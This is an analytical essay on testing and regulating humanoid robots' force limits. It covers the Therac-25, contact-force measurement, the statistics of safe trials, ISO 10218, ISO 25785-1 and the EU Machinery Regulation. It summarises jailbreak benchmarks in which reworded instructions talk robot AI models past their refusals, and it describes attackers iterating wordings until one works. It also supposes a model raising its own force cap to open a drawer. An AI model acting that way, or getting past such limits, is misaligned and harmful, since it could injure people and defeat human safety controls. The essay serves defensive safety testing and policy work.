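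Agility Robotics takes a more traditional approach at one auto-parts factory, where its humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage. A barrier that is strong enough and far enough from the robots protects people who stay outside it from kicks and falls as well as excessive hand force. This protection doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement, but people can't work beside the robots.

Cobot comes closest to limiting the machine itself. Its founder, Brad Porter, said its wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have "shattering grip strength", because pushing hospital carts and sorting parts don't require it. That suits a robot with a few known jobs, but a general-purpose humanoid is harder to limit this way because its maker has to allow for the heaviest task any customer might want.

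Walking speed isn't necessarily safe, either. At 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace, a limb with an effective mass of 5 kg would hit a chest with about 467 N, well above the 280 N limit. Porter's argument is stronger for grip than for collisions.

Humanoid makers told the Journal they knew of no one their robots had seriously injured or killed. The Journal also mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Few humanoids work close to people so far, and Agility's robots work behind a barrier, so the lack of known serious injuries is weak evidence that humanoids are safe. An ISO expert panel is working on the risk of falls and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

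### The Therac-25

The best-known argument for keeping both software and hardware protection comes from medicine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that used either electrons or X-rays, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Some patients died, and others were seriously injured.

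Software controlled the whole Therac-25, whereas earlier models in the series used it mainly to make manual operation more convenient. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state, and relied on software for safety checks instead.

Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths of patients treated with its successor, the Therac-25, in Tyler, Texas. The error was fairly harmless on the Therac-20 because that machine still had hardware interlocks.

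The same request can produce a faster push when engineers transfer control software from a light robot to a stronger one. Without its software guardrail, the humanoid in the University of Colorado experiments would have started its push at ten times the industrial arm's speed.

Leveson and Turner also found that fixing individual errors didn't make the Therac-25 safe, because in complex software "there will always be another bug." The same reasoning applies to AI models that accept harmful requests. Developers can train a model to refuse each wording that gets past it, but they can't test every possible wording. A slower motor limits how hard the robot can hit if the model accepts a wording they missed.

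Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, also criticizes relying on calculated failure rates. These calculations often leave out mistakes in software requirements, even though she attributes nearly all software-related accidents to such mistakes. The failure rates used to determine performance levels leave them out too. Leveson recommends designing for the worst case instead, which for a humanoid means calculating how hard it could hit if every software limit failed.

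The Therac-25 is an imperfect comparison because its designers could define certain combinations of beam strength and equipment position as always dangerous and use an interlock to block them. A force of 150 N from a robot may be dangerous to a face and necessary for lifting a box, so a simple mechanical device can't always distinguish safe from unsafe use. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, because poor management and inadequate investigation of earlier incidents contributed. Similarly, adding a clutch to a humanoid wouldn't make up for a company ignoring reports of near misses.

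Hardware protection also achieves less if software can turn it off. Leveson found that many industries had replaced hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the backups that remained. For example, a humanoid might have a relay that can disconnect its arms. If the AI model's computer can hold that relay closed, the protection still depends on the computer that receives the instructions, even though the relay may look like an independent safeguard on a wiring diagram.

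## How to test whether language can defeat a force limit

No published test appears to have measured a humanoid's contact force while people tried to talk it past its limits. Researchers have measured how hard a humanoid presses on a dummy and, separately, have tried to talk AI models into harmful actions.

A convincing test would need two parts. In the first, testers would give the whole robot spoken and written instructions and measure how hard it hits or squeezes a dummy. In the second, they would leave language out and send the most dangerous commands the robot's controller can produce to the limiter, the part that enforces the force limit.

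### What researchers have measured so far

The closest force measurements come from *GentleHumanoid* (2025), which tested gentle contact rather than persuasion. In its experiments, a Unitree G1 hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure-sensing pads. The researchers also misaligned the mannequin to see how hard the robot would press if the hug went wrong. The robot's learned controller has a user-adjustable force limit. When the researchers set it to 10 N and pushed on the robot's wrist, the force ranged from about 5 to 15 N depending on posture, so the setting was more of a target than a strict ceiling.

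Other research on testing humanoids concerns balance. The roboticist Bowen Weng has a US government grant to develop standard tests of how stable legged robots are, according to Iowa State University's *The value of physical intelligence*.

Attempts to talk robots into causing harm have mostly taken place in software. For *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,350 hazardous tasks for a robot in 45 simulated rooms, then reworded each in six ways meant to get past a model's refusal. They gave the tasks to five vision-language models and scored whether each model refused, whether it produced a coherent plan, and whether the simulator could carry out the plan.

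These scores can differ widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash planned 63% of the plainly worded tasks that would harm a person, but the simulator completed only 0.2% of them. Liu and colleagues explain that a plan can fail because the simulator doesn't support an action or an object is in the wrong state. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a real robot would be safe. Completion scores also don't measure how hard the robot pushed, so a light tap and a bone-breaking blow could get the same score.

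Rewording requests to disguise them didn't consistently reduce refusals. For tasks that would harm a person, Gemini's refusals rose from 32% to 55% on average, while those of GLM-4V, a smaller open model, fell from 90% to 58%. A good test should therefore include both plain and disguised requests.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes excessive force and pressure among its 18 categories of harm, which are based partly on ISO's robot standards. The model being tested receives one image and one instruction in English and can answer only "okay" or "deny". One type of attack got Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, to accept 94% to 100% of the harmful instructions in four of the six datasets. But an "okay" doesn't show how much force a robot would use, and a limiter might still stop the movement. Only five of the 90 harmful instructions in the researchers' own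 balanced dataset concern force or pressure.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured force, but in simulation. They ran 24 VLAs on ordinary tasks with no people in the scene and nobody trying to cause harm. They counted any contact above 200 N as a violation, along with problems such as tilting a full cup. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks but broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. Fan and colleagues caution that the simulated forces may be inaccurate because the simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short peaks.

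*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers both excessive force and instructions that hijack the robot, but it too uses simulated robots. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) arranges such benchmarks from those that check text to those that simulate the robot's interaction with its surroundings. Measuring force on a physical dummy would go a step beyond simulation.

| Study | Tries to get the AI to do harm? | What it measures | Force on a physical dummy? |
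|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Refusals, plans and simulated actions | No |
| Yeke and colleagues | Yes | "Okay" or "deny" | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Force and torque the model requests | No |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA* | Yes | Safety violations in simulation | No |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Contact forces and other violations in simulation | No |
| *GentleHumanoid* | No | Contact forces of a real humanoid | Yes |

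### How to measure the force of a contact

A force-measuring device stands in for the part of the body the robot might hit. It has a force sensor, a spring about as stiff as that body part, and a soft layer that simulates flesh. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes one with a spring stiffness of 75 N/mm, the ISO/TS 15066 value for a hand. The device measures forces up to 500 N to within 3 N.

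ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to make such measurements. It covers the design and calibration of the measuring device, where to place it, how to run the test, and what to report, with separate methods for crushing and for impacts. A test of a humanoid would need both methods because, as Zanella and colleagues explain, a robot can strike a person and then crush them in the same collision.

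To measure crushing, testers mount the device on a rigid support. For impacts, ISO/PAS 5672 allows either a device that can move when struck or a fixed one, if testers convert its reading. The conversion matters most for light body parts. With the 5 kg example robot, fixing the device in place roughly triples the force of a blow to the hand but adds only 6% to the force of a blow to the chest.

The device also has to take readings quickly. If the example robot hits a skull, the force peaks after about 6 milliseconds. The device in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* takes 1,000 readings a second, enough for about six before the peak. A system that takes 50 readings a second, the rate of the force controller in the Colorado experiments, could miss the impact entirely.

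Pressure is harder to measure than force. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests with films that turn red under pressure, including one in which a humanoid's arm hit a punching bag. The most sensitive film responds only above 2.5 MPa, but the ISO clamping limits start at about 1 MPa, so an unmarked film wouldn't prove that the robot stayed within them.

Electronic pads can measure lower pressures but may understate the pressure of small contacts. Each sensing cell on the *GentleHumanoid* mannequin covers about 36 mm². If a screwdriver tip with an area of 5 mm² presses on one cell with 20 N, the pressure under the tip is 4 MPa, but the average over the cell is 0.56 MPa.

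ISO/PAS 5672 applies to robots that professionals use in industry and services. According to ISO, testers can also use its methods for consumer and medical robots where appropriate. But it doesn't cover the danger of a robot falling or how to find the contacts that need testing. Those contacts are fairly easy to find for a factory arm that repeats the same movement, but a humanoid could hit almost any part of a person, depending on what somebody asks it to do.

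Testers could deal with this by covering a whole dummy with pads to find where the robot makes contact, then replaying the recorded movement against a calibrated device at that spot. The device would need a wide force range, because the one-radian kick from the previous section would hit a chest with about 2,000 N. The researchers who mapped collision forces discarded readings above their device's 500 N limit. That is reasonable when fitting a model, but those readings would matter most in a safety test.

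Measured forces also vary a lot. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot pressed on a measuring device with 98 ± 44 N. The force varied partly with how accurately the robot hit the device and when it received the stop command. The average is well below the 140 N limit for a clamped hand, but if 44 N is the standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about one contact in six would exceed the limit.

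For this reason, testers should report the worst contact as well as the average. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a safety margin that makes different contacts comparable:

margin = 1 − F/F_max

The safety margin is (F_max − F) / F_max, where F is the measured force and F_max is the limit for that contact. If the limit for a clamped hand is 140 N, a 98 N push has a margin of 0.3 and a 210 N push has a margin of −0.5. Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend reporting rare events, because a single spike in force may matter more than many normal trials.

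### The language test

Testers run the language test on the complete robot with its normal settings, including the AI model, any software guardrails and the safety controller. They put the dummy within the robot's reach and keep people out of that area. A loose overhead harness can catch the robot if it falls, while leaving its arms free to move.

The instructions should cover several ways of asking for a harmful push:

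- Direct requests that state the harm.
- Requests that give the same push a harmless or helpful purpose.
- Conversations that build up to the push over several turns. In Alt's experiments, some models gave in only after an operator insisted.
- Requests in several languages, including ones in which developers have done less safety training.
- Written instructions in the scene that the robot's camera can read.

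The test should also include ordinary requests, because a robot can use too much force without anyone intending it. In one case from *RedVLA* (2026), a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the open bottom drawer blocked it. The robot kept pushing with more than 100 N while hardly moving. Testers should therefore vary the scene as well as the wording, for example by changing what the robot is holding and whether the dummy's hand is free or trapped.

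Testers also need to count attempts in which the robot fails its task. Fan and colleagues found that 58% of failed attempts broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. A robot that misses the cup and crushes the dummy's fingers has failed the handover, but the test should still detect that kind of result.

For every attempt, testers should record the instruction, the model's answer, the command it sent, whether a guardrail or the safety controller intervened, and the force, pressure and speed of any contact. An external camera system should measure speed, because the robot's own sensors could be wrong. These records show which safeguard stopped the robot. If the AI model refuses 270 of 300 requests, at most 30 tested the limiter, so 300 attempts that never exceeded a limit would provide much less evidence about the limiter than about the model.

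The dummy could also affect the result. A model may reasonably follow an instruction to hit something it recognizes as a dummy, or may not refuse because it mistakes the dummy for furniture. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll in the RoboHarm tests. Testers can ask the model to describe the scene in a separate trial, but they can't be certain it would treat a real person the same way.

### What 300 safe trials prove

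Suppose the robot goes through 300 trials without exceeding the force limit. If the trials were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding it, the chance of 300 safe trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot exceeds the limit in less than about 1% of trials.

For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table assumes that each trial takes two minutes.

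| Trials without an exceedance | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 weeks |

An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because a care home that gave its robots 100 similar instructions a day could still average one exceedance a day.

Safety engineers usually work with much lower rates. The performance level of many industrial arms allows no more than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour this way therefore takes

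T = 3/10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

That is about 340 years for one robot, or more than three years for 100 robots, running day and night. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Engineers therefore estimate such low rates mainly from component reliability and how the system detects faults, rather than by waiting for failures.

Repeating the same sentence doesn't help as much as the table suggests. Suppose the 300 trials use 30 wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

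### Why a persistent attacker changes the odds

The calculation also assumes that people in the real world will choose instructions the way the testers did. An attacker who wants the robot to hurt someone will keep changing the wording until a version works, then reuse it.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past every safeguard. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that work, while an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 12 seconds per attempt, roughly the time Gemini took to plan a push in the Colorado experiments, 3,000 attempts would take 10 hours. The attacker could then reuse a working wording and succeed nearly every time, as could anyone else who learned it.

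The attempts aren't independent either, because a partial success suggests what to try next. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find task requests that made a humanoid collide with something despite its software safety filter. The search found 1.86 times as many successful attacks as random choice according to the paper's introduction, and three times as many according to its abstract. The study concerned collisions rather than force limits, but a directed search could have the same advantage against those too.

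Tests should use people and programs that adapt their instructions to the robot's responses. If none of them gets the robot to exceed its force limit, testers should report their effort, such as 200 hours of work by ten people. They should not derive a failure rate from it, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed in the first hour.

### The limiter test

The limiter test avoids this problem by replacing the AI model with a program that sends commands directly to the motion controller. People can write an unlimited number of sentences, but the AI model can affect the robot only through the commands it sends. For example, a seven-joint arm that accepts a torque for each joint receives seven numbers, each with a minimum and maximum value.

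If c is a command and s is the physical situation, including the robot's posture, speed and load, the contact force is some function F(c, s). The testers look for the combination that produces the highest force and check that

F(c, s) ≤ F_max

for every command the controller can produce and every situation the robot can get into. If this holds, no instruction can exceed the limit, because even the most persuasive one can produce only a command that the limiter already handles. The wording then no longer matters for that limit, although it still matters for hazards such as a knife.

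The formula includes the situation because an instruction can change that too. The limiter therefore has to work with the heaviest load, in the postures where its force estimate is least accurate, and at the highest speed the robot can reach.

Testers can't try every combination of joint torques. Seven joints with ten torque settings each give 10 million possible commands, which would take 38 years to test at two minutes per trial, even in a single posture. Testers could start with the 128 combinations in which each joint is at its highest or lowest torque, but the greatest force may come from a combination that includes intermediate torques.

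Calculations and simulations can narrow the search. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* measured impacts at 27 positions around each arm, used them to predict the force elsewhere, and checked the predictions at 16 more positions. Testers of a humanoid could use a similar map to identify the most dangerous positions and concentrate their measurements there, to try to find the worst case before an attacker does.

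Testers also need to send sequences of commands. A limiter may handle each command safely on its own but fail when commands arrive in quick succession or resume immediately after a protective stop. Bao and colleagues found failures in all seven types of safety filter they examined, which is a good reason to test the assumptions behind a mathematical guarantee before accepting it.

If the robot has several limiters, testers should check each with the others switched off. Otherwise a working software guardrail could hide a fault in the safety controller behind it. Some of these trials could damage the robot, so testers may need a rig that supports its body and catches its limbs.

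A few safeguards don't suit this test. If a second language model judges the plan, the testers would again face unlimited possible inputs. If a guardrail chooses its limit from the AI model's description of what the robot is touching, the testers have to assume the description could be wrong, so they would give the guardrail the description that allows the most force, then measure the contact with a dummy's face or hand.

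The language test is still necessary after the limiter passes its own test. If an instruction then makes the robot exceed a limit, the testers have either missed a dangerous situation or overlooked a way for the AI model to bypass the limiter. The language test can reveal such mistakes, but it can't prove that none remain.

### Can the AI model change the limit?

Passing the limiter test shows little if the AI model can raise the limit afterwards. Some research robots deliberately allow this. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control two kinds of robot arm and let it adjust a soft force limit as it worked. It can choose a low limit while feeling for a socket and a higher one while pushing the plug in. The system fully inserted 136 of 150 plugs, with typical peak forces of about 20 N.

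A limit that the model can change wouldn't protect a person from a harmful instruction, so a limiter test of Shan and colleagues' system would have to use the highest value the model can select. The system also applies the limit separately along three perpendicular directions, so with a setting of 20 N, a diagonal push could reach about 35 N without exceeding the limit in any of them.

In *ForceHarness* (2026), the interface for a real robot arm checks each command and caps the force the model can request at 10 to 20 N, depending on the tool and the task. The model can still choose a value below the cap. Testers would need to check that the model can't raise the cap by naming a different tool or task, and that the measured force doesn't exceed the requested force.

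To check a humanoid, testers should list everything that affects the limiter's decision, including the thresholds, the declared weight of the load, the zone the robot is in and the signal that resets it after a stop. They should then assume that an attacker controls the AI model's computer and try to change each item from that computer. This is stricter than asking the model to change a setting, because the model might refuse even if its computer could make the change.

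Testers should also compare the stored settings before and after every session. A checksum like the one on Techman's arms makes this quick, but it may not cover the declared weight of the load. Testers should inspect the wiring of any signal that changes which limits apply.

### When to repeat the tests

Testers have to repeat the whole language test for each new version of the AI model, because it may respond differently to any instruction. The limiter test remains valid as long as the limiter, the robot's hardware and the commands it accepts stay the same. This helps a manufacturer that updates its AI model every month but its motors every few years.

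The manufacturer has to repeat the settings check after every update, because new software may give the model access it didn't have before. A different gripper, a heavier permitted load or new motor software can change the contact force, so each requires a new limiter test. If the AI model runs on another company's servers, it may change without the robot's owner doing anything. The robot should therefore record which version it is using and block operation near people if that version is untested.

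Each new language test should repeat some of the old instructions to show whether the robot has become better or worse. It should also include new ones that the developers haven't seen. Otherwise they could train the model to refuse the sentences in the test without making it any better at refusing the same request in different words.

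## What safety standards and European law require

A manufacturer can run tests like these voluntarily, but safety standards and laws determine what it must do before selling a robot. Three documents come closest to covering a person who uses spoken or written instructions to override a force limit: ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots; ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for robots that have to balance; and the European Union's Machinery Regulation.

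Only the regulation is law. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference covered by ZDNet Korea that companies still have little choice about following a standard once customers or regulators demand certification.

### ISO 10218: safety functions for factory robots

ISO 10218 is meant for workplaces where an employer decides who may come near the robot. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because a factory arm has no tool or task until an integrator adds them, but a home humanoid has no integrator. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* also excludes healthcare robots and the lifting of people from the scope of Part 1, so a care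 robot would fall outside it too.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, Markus Winter lists three ways a safety function can be reliable enough. It can meet the old minimum of PL d with Category 3, which means that no single fault disables it. It can also meet SIL 2, a comparable grade from another functional-safety standard, either by tolerating one hardware fault or by having fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Doosan's force limit, at 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would meet that last requirement. A force limit in ordinary software has no assessed failure rate, so its maker couldn't show that it meets any of the three.

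The 2025 edition also has a new cybersecurity clause, which applies only to the extent that cybersecurity affects robot safety, according to The Robot Report. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025* lists threat assessments, which identify who might interfere with a machine and how, among the edition's main topics. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, lists new clauses for Part 1, none of which is specifically about instructions in natural language.

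Persuading a robot doesn't fit neatly under cybersecurity, because a worker who uses the robot's own microphone to tell it to push harder hasn't broken into anything. An assessor could still cover such instructions by requiring a limiter test and a settings check like those in the previous section.

The rules on operating modes also help. ANSI, the US standards institute, explains that the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a key, but that manufacturers may use codes instead. Codes protect less well if the AI model has access to them.

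### ISO 25785-1: robots that can fall over

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of robots that move around. The standard for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover factories, and the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade body MTA circulated for comment in 2025, cites these gaps as the reason for a new standard.

Franklin said the industry struggled to agree on what a humanoid is, because the machines differ in their number of arms and legs, and some have wheels. The committee therefore defined the group by its hazard, which is that the robots could lose their balance without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial mobile robots of any shape with this hazard, including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

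More than 120 experts from 17 countries are drafting the standard in a working group of ISO's robotics committee. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which puts publication at around May 2028. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft, an early stage at which the committee's members comment on the text. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

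The draft's public abstract mentions neither AI control nor malicious instructions. The draft does cover hazards under "specified conditions of misuse which are reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer". Workers telling a robot to exceed its limits could be one of those conditions, but only if the final text specifies it, which the committee still has time to do.

Voice control alone wouldn't take a robot out of the draft standard's scope. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, such as remote-controlled ones, but that exclusion doesn't cover a humanoid that hears "fetch the box" and plans its own route.

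ISO's robotics committee has also set up a working group on datasets for humanoids. Franklin expects it to discuss what data AI-based humanoids need to be safe and reliable. Better data might improve an AI model's refusals, but a force limit that doesn't depend on the model would still need separate requirements.

European standards bodies began work on adopting ISO 25785-1 in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. If the European Commission formally recognizes the European version under the Machinery Regulation, authorities will presume that robots built to it meet the legal requirements it covers.

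### The Machinery Regulation: tampering, attacks and changed settings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it in the EU. Three of them are directly relevant to force limits.

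Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning altered or damaged software. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to the machine's compliance and make sure they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". A stored force threshold is data of this kind. Connecting another device, such as a phone, must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. But the section wouldn't cover a conversation that leads a robot to do something harmful without altering its software or settings.

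Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The text doesn't limit such attempts to hacking, and a spoken request seems to qualify if the speaker means harm. After the press coverage of the pellet gun video, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such a request was unforeseeable.

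However, the regulation doesn't define "third parties". A hostile visitor is presumably a third party, but the robot's owner may not be, because Annex III counts anyone who operates or adjusts a machine as an operator. The presenter in the video also wasn't malicious.

Section 1.1.2 fills part of this gap. It requires manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". An obvious example is owners testing what they can get their robot to do by talking to it. If such use would create a risk, the manufacturer must design the machine to prevent that use.

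The strongest protection against spoken or written instructions is another part of section 1.2.1, on settings. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to establish the limits of the safety functions. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This requirement appears twice, with different punctuation. The first version says "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, which a manufacturer might read as protecting only settings or rules that the machine or its operators generated. The second version has a comma after "rules", which makes it clearer that the manufacturer has to prevent changes made by the machine or its operators.

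This rule applies whatever the reason for a change, whether an attacker has lied to the AI model, the owner is impatient, or the model has learned that pushing harder opens more drawers. A commercial robot could still let its AI model adjust a soft force limit, as GPT-6 Astra did in the plug-insertion experiments, but only below a ceiling that the model couldn't raise. Those experiments may fall outside the regulation, which exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories.

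Section 1.2.1 has further rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software ensures its safety functions, it must also record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether these rules apply to a robot whose AI model stays fixed between updates. Limiting a robot to its defined task also restricts it very little if the manufacturer defines that task broadly, for example as "help around the house".

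Under Annex III, a manufacturer that can't fully meet a requirement with current technology must come as close as possible. That could excuse an AI model that doesn't refuse every harmful request, since nobody knows how to build one that does. It would be a weak justification for a force limit that the model can change, because makers of industrial arms already keep their limits in separate safety controllers.

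Among Annex III's requirements for all machines, only the section on ergonomics mentions spoken words. It requires some autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, including verbally, and to explain what they are going to do. Annex III therefore covers speech as a way to make a machine easier to work with but does not identify it as a possible means of attack, so manufacturers have to recognize that risk themselves.

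### What changed in July 2026

In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Before then, safety-related AI in machinery would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. The Omnibus instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the start date is still January 2027. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 are also unchanged.

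Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticizes the change for leaving machinery in a "two-year limbo" without AI-specific duties. Those duties are missing for now, but moving them isn't the only cause, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028. The move itself will create a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

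More importantly, the new requirements might not cover the AI that takes a robot's spoken instructions. They are for high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. A camera system that detects people and stops the robot would be a safety component, but a VLM that takes instructions and only plans the robot's movements might not be. Sections 1.1.2 and 1.2.1 would still apply to the robot as a whole.

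### A voice-controlled humanoid for the home

Suppose a company starts selling a voice-controlled home humanoid in Europe in 2027. A line of code on the same computer as the AI model caps the force of each robot hand at 140 N, the PFL limit for a person's clamped hand, but this cap is a software guardrail, not a safety-rated limit.

ISO 10218 doesn't apply, because the robot is a consumer product. If the company followed the standard voluntarily, it would have to replace the line of code with a force limit that meets one of the three reliability options. ISO 25785-1 won't apply even after publication, because it excludes household use. The same robot would be in scope if the company sold it to a warehouse closed to the public.

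The closest standard is ISO 13482, for service robots. ISO is revising the 2014 edition to cover both personal and commercial use outside industry and medicine, but hadn't published the revision by April 2026.

Even the Machinery Regulation might not apply. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they are covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A humanoid that washes dishes might count as one because of the work it does, or might not because it weighs as much as a person and can kick. If authorities decided that it was an appliance, other European product laws would still apply, but the regulation's rules on malicious attempts and changed settings would not.

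If the regulation applies, the cap counts as a safety function even though its code has no safety rating, because the regulation defines safety functions by their purpose. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. The company would therefore have to show that people stay safe if the computer crashes or the code has a bug, which would be difficult with one line of code as the only safeguard.

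The table shows how Annex III would apply to several ways of getting past the cap or causing harm below it.

| What happens | Most relevant requirement | Does it clearly apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile visitor talks the AI model into raising the cap | 1.2.1, malicious attempts and changed settings | Yes |
| The owner talks the model into raising the cap | 1.2.1, changed settings | Yes |
| The model raises the cap by itself to open a stuck drawer | 1.2.1, changed settings | Yes |
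| An intruder changes the cap through a connected phone | 1.1.9, connected devices and critical data | Yes |
| The owner, as a joke, has the robot shove a guest with less than 140 N | 1.1.2, foreseeable misuse | Partly, because the cap works as designed |
| Someone persuades the robot to cut a person with a kitchen knife | 1.1.2 and 1.2.1, depending on who asks | Partly, because no setting changes |

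In the first four cases, the company has to keep the AI model and other devices from changing the cap. Annex III doesn't prescribe how, but the code would need much stronger protection than it has on a computer the model can control. In the last two cases, the company has to reduce the risk, but Annex III sets no measurable limit. Its restriction on sharp edges applies to a machine's own accessible parts, so it doesn't cover a knife from the kitchen drawer.

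The regulation also sets the order in which the company must deal with risks. The company must start with the design, which for this robot could mean slower motors or lighter arms. Protective measures such as a force limit come next, and warnings to the user come last. A line in the manual telling owners not to ask the robot to hit people would therefore not be enough if the company could have prevented the blow.

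Annex III poses a further problem for two-legged robots. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and losing power must not create a hazard. Machines that aren't stable enough must be anchored, which isn't possible for a walking robot. An emergency stop also must not create additional risks, so simply cutting power to the legs may not be acceptable.

The regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A force limit set by a fixed line of code doesn't use machine learning, so the company could probably assess the limit itself and put the robot on sale.
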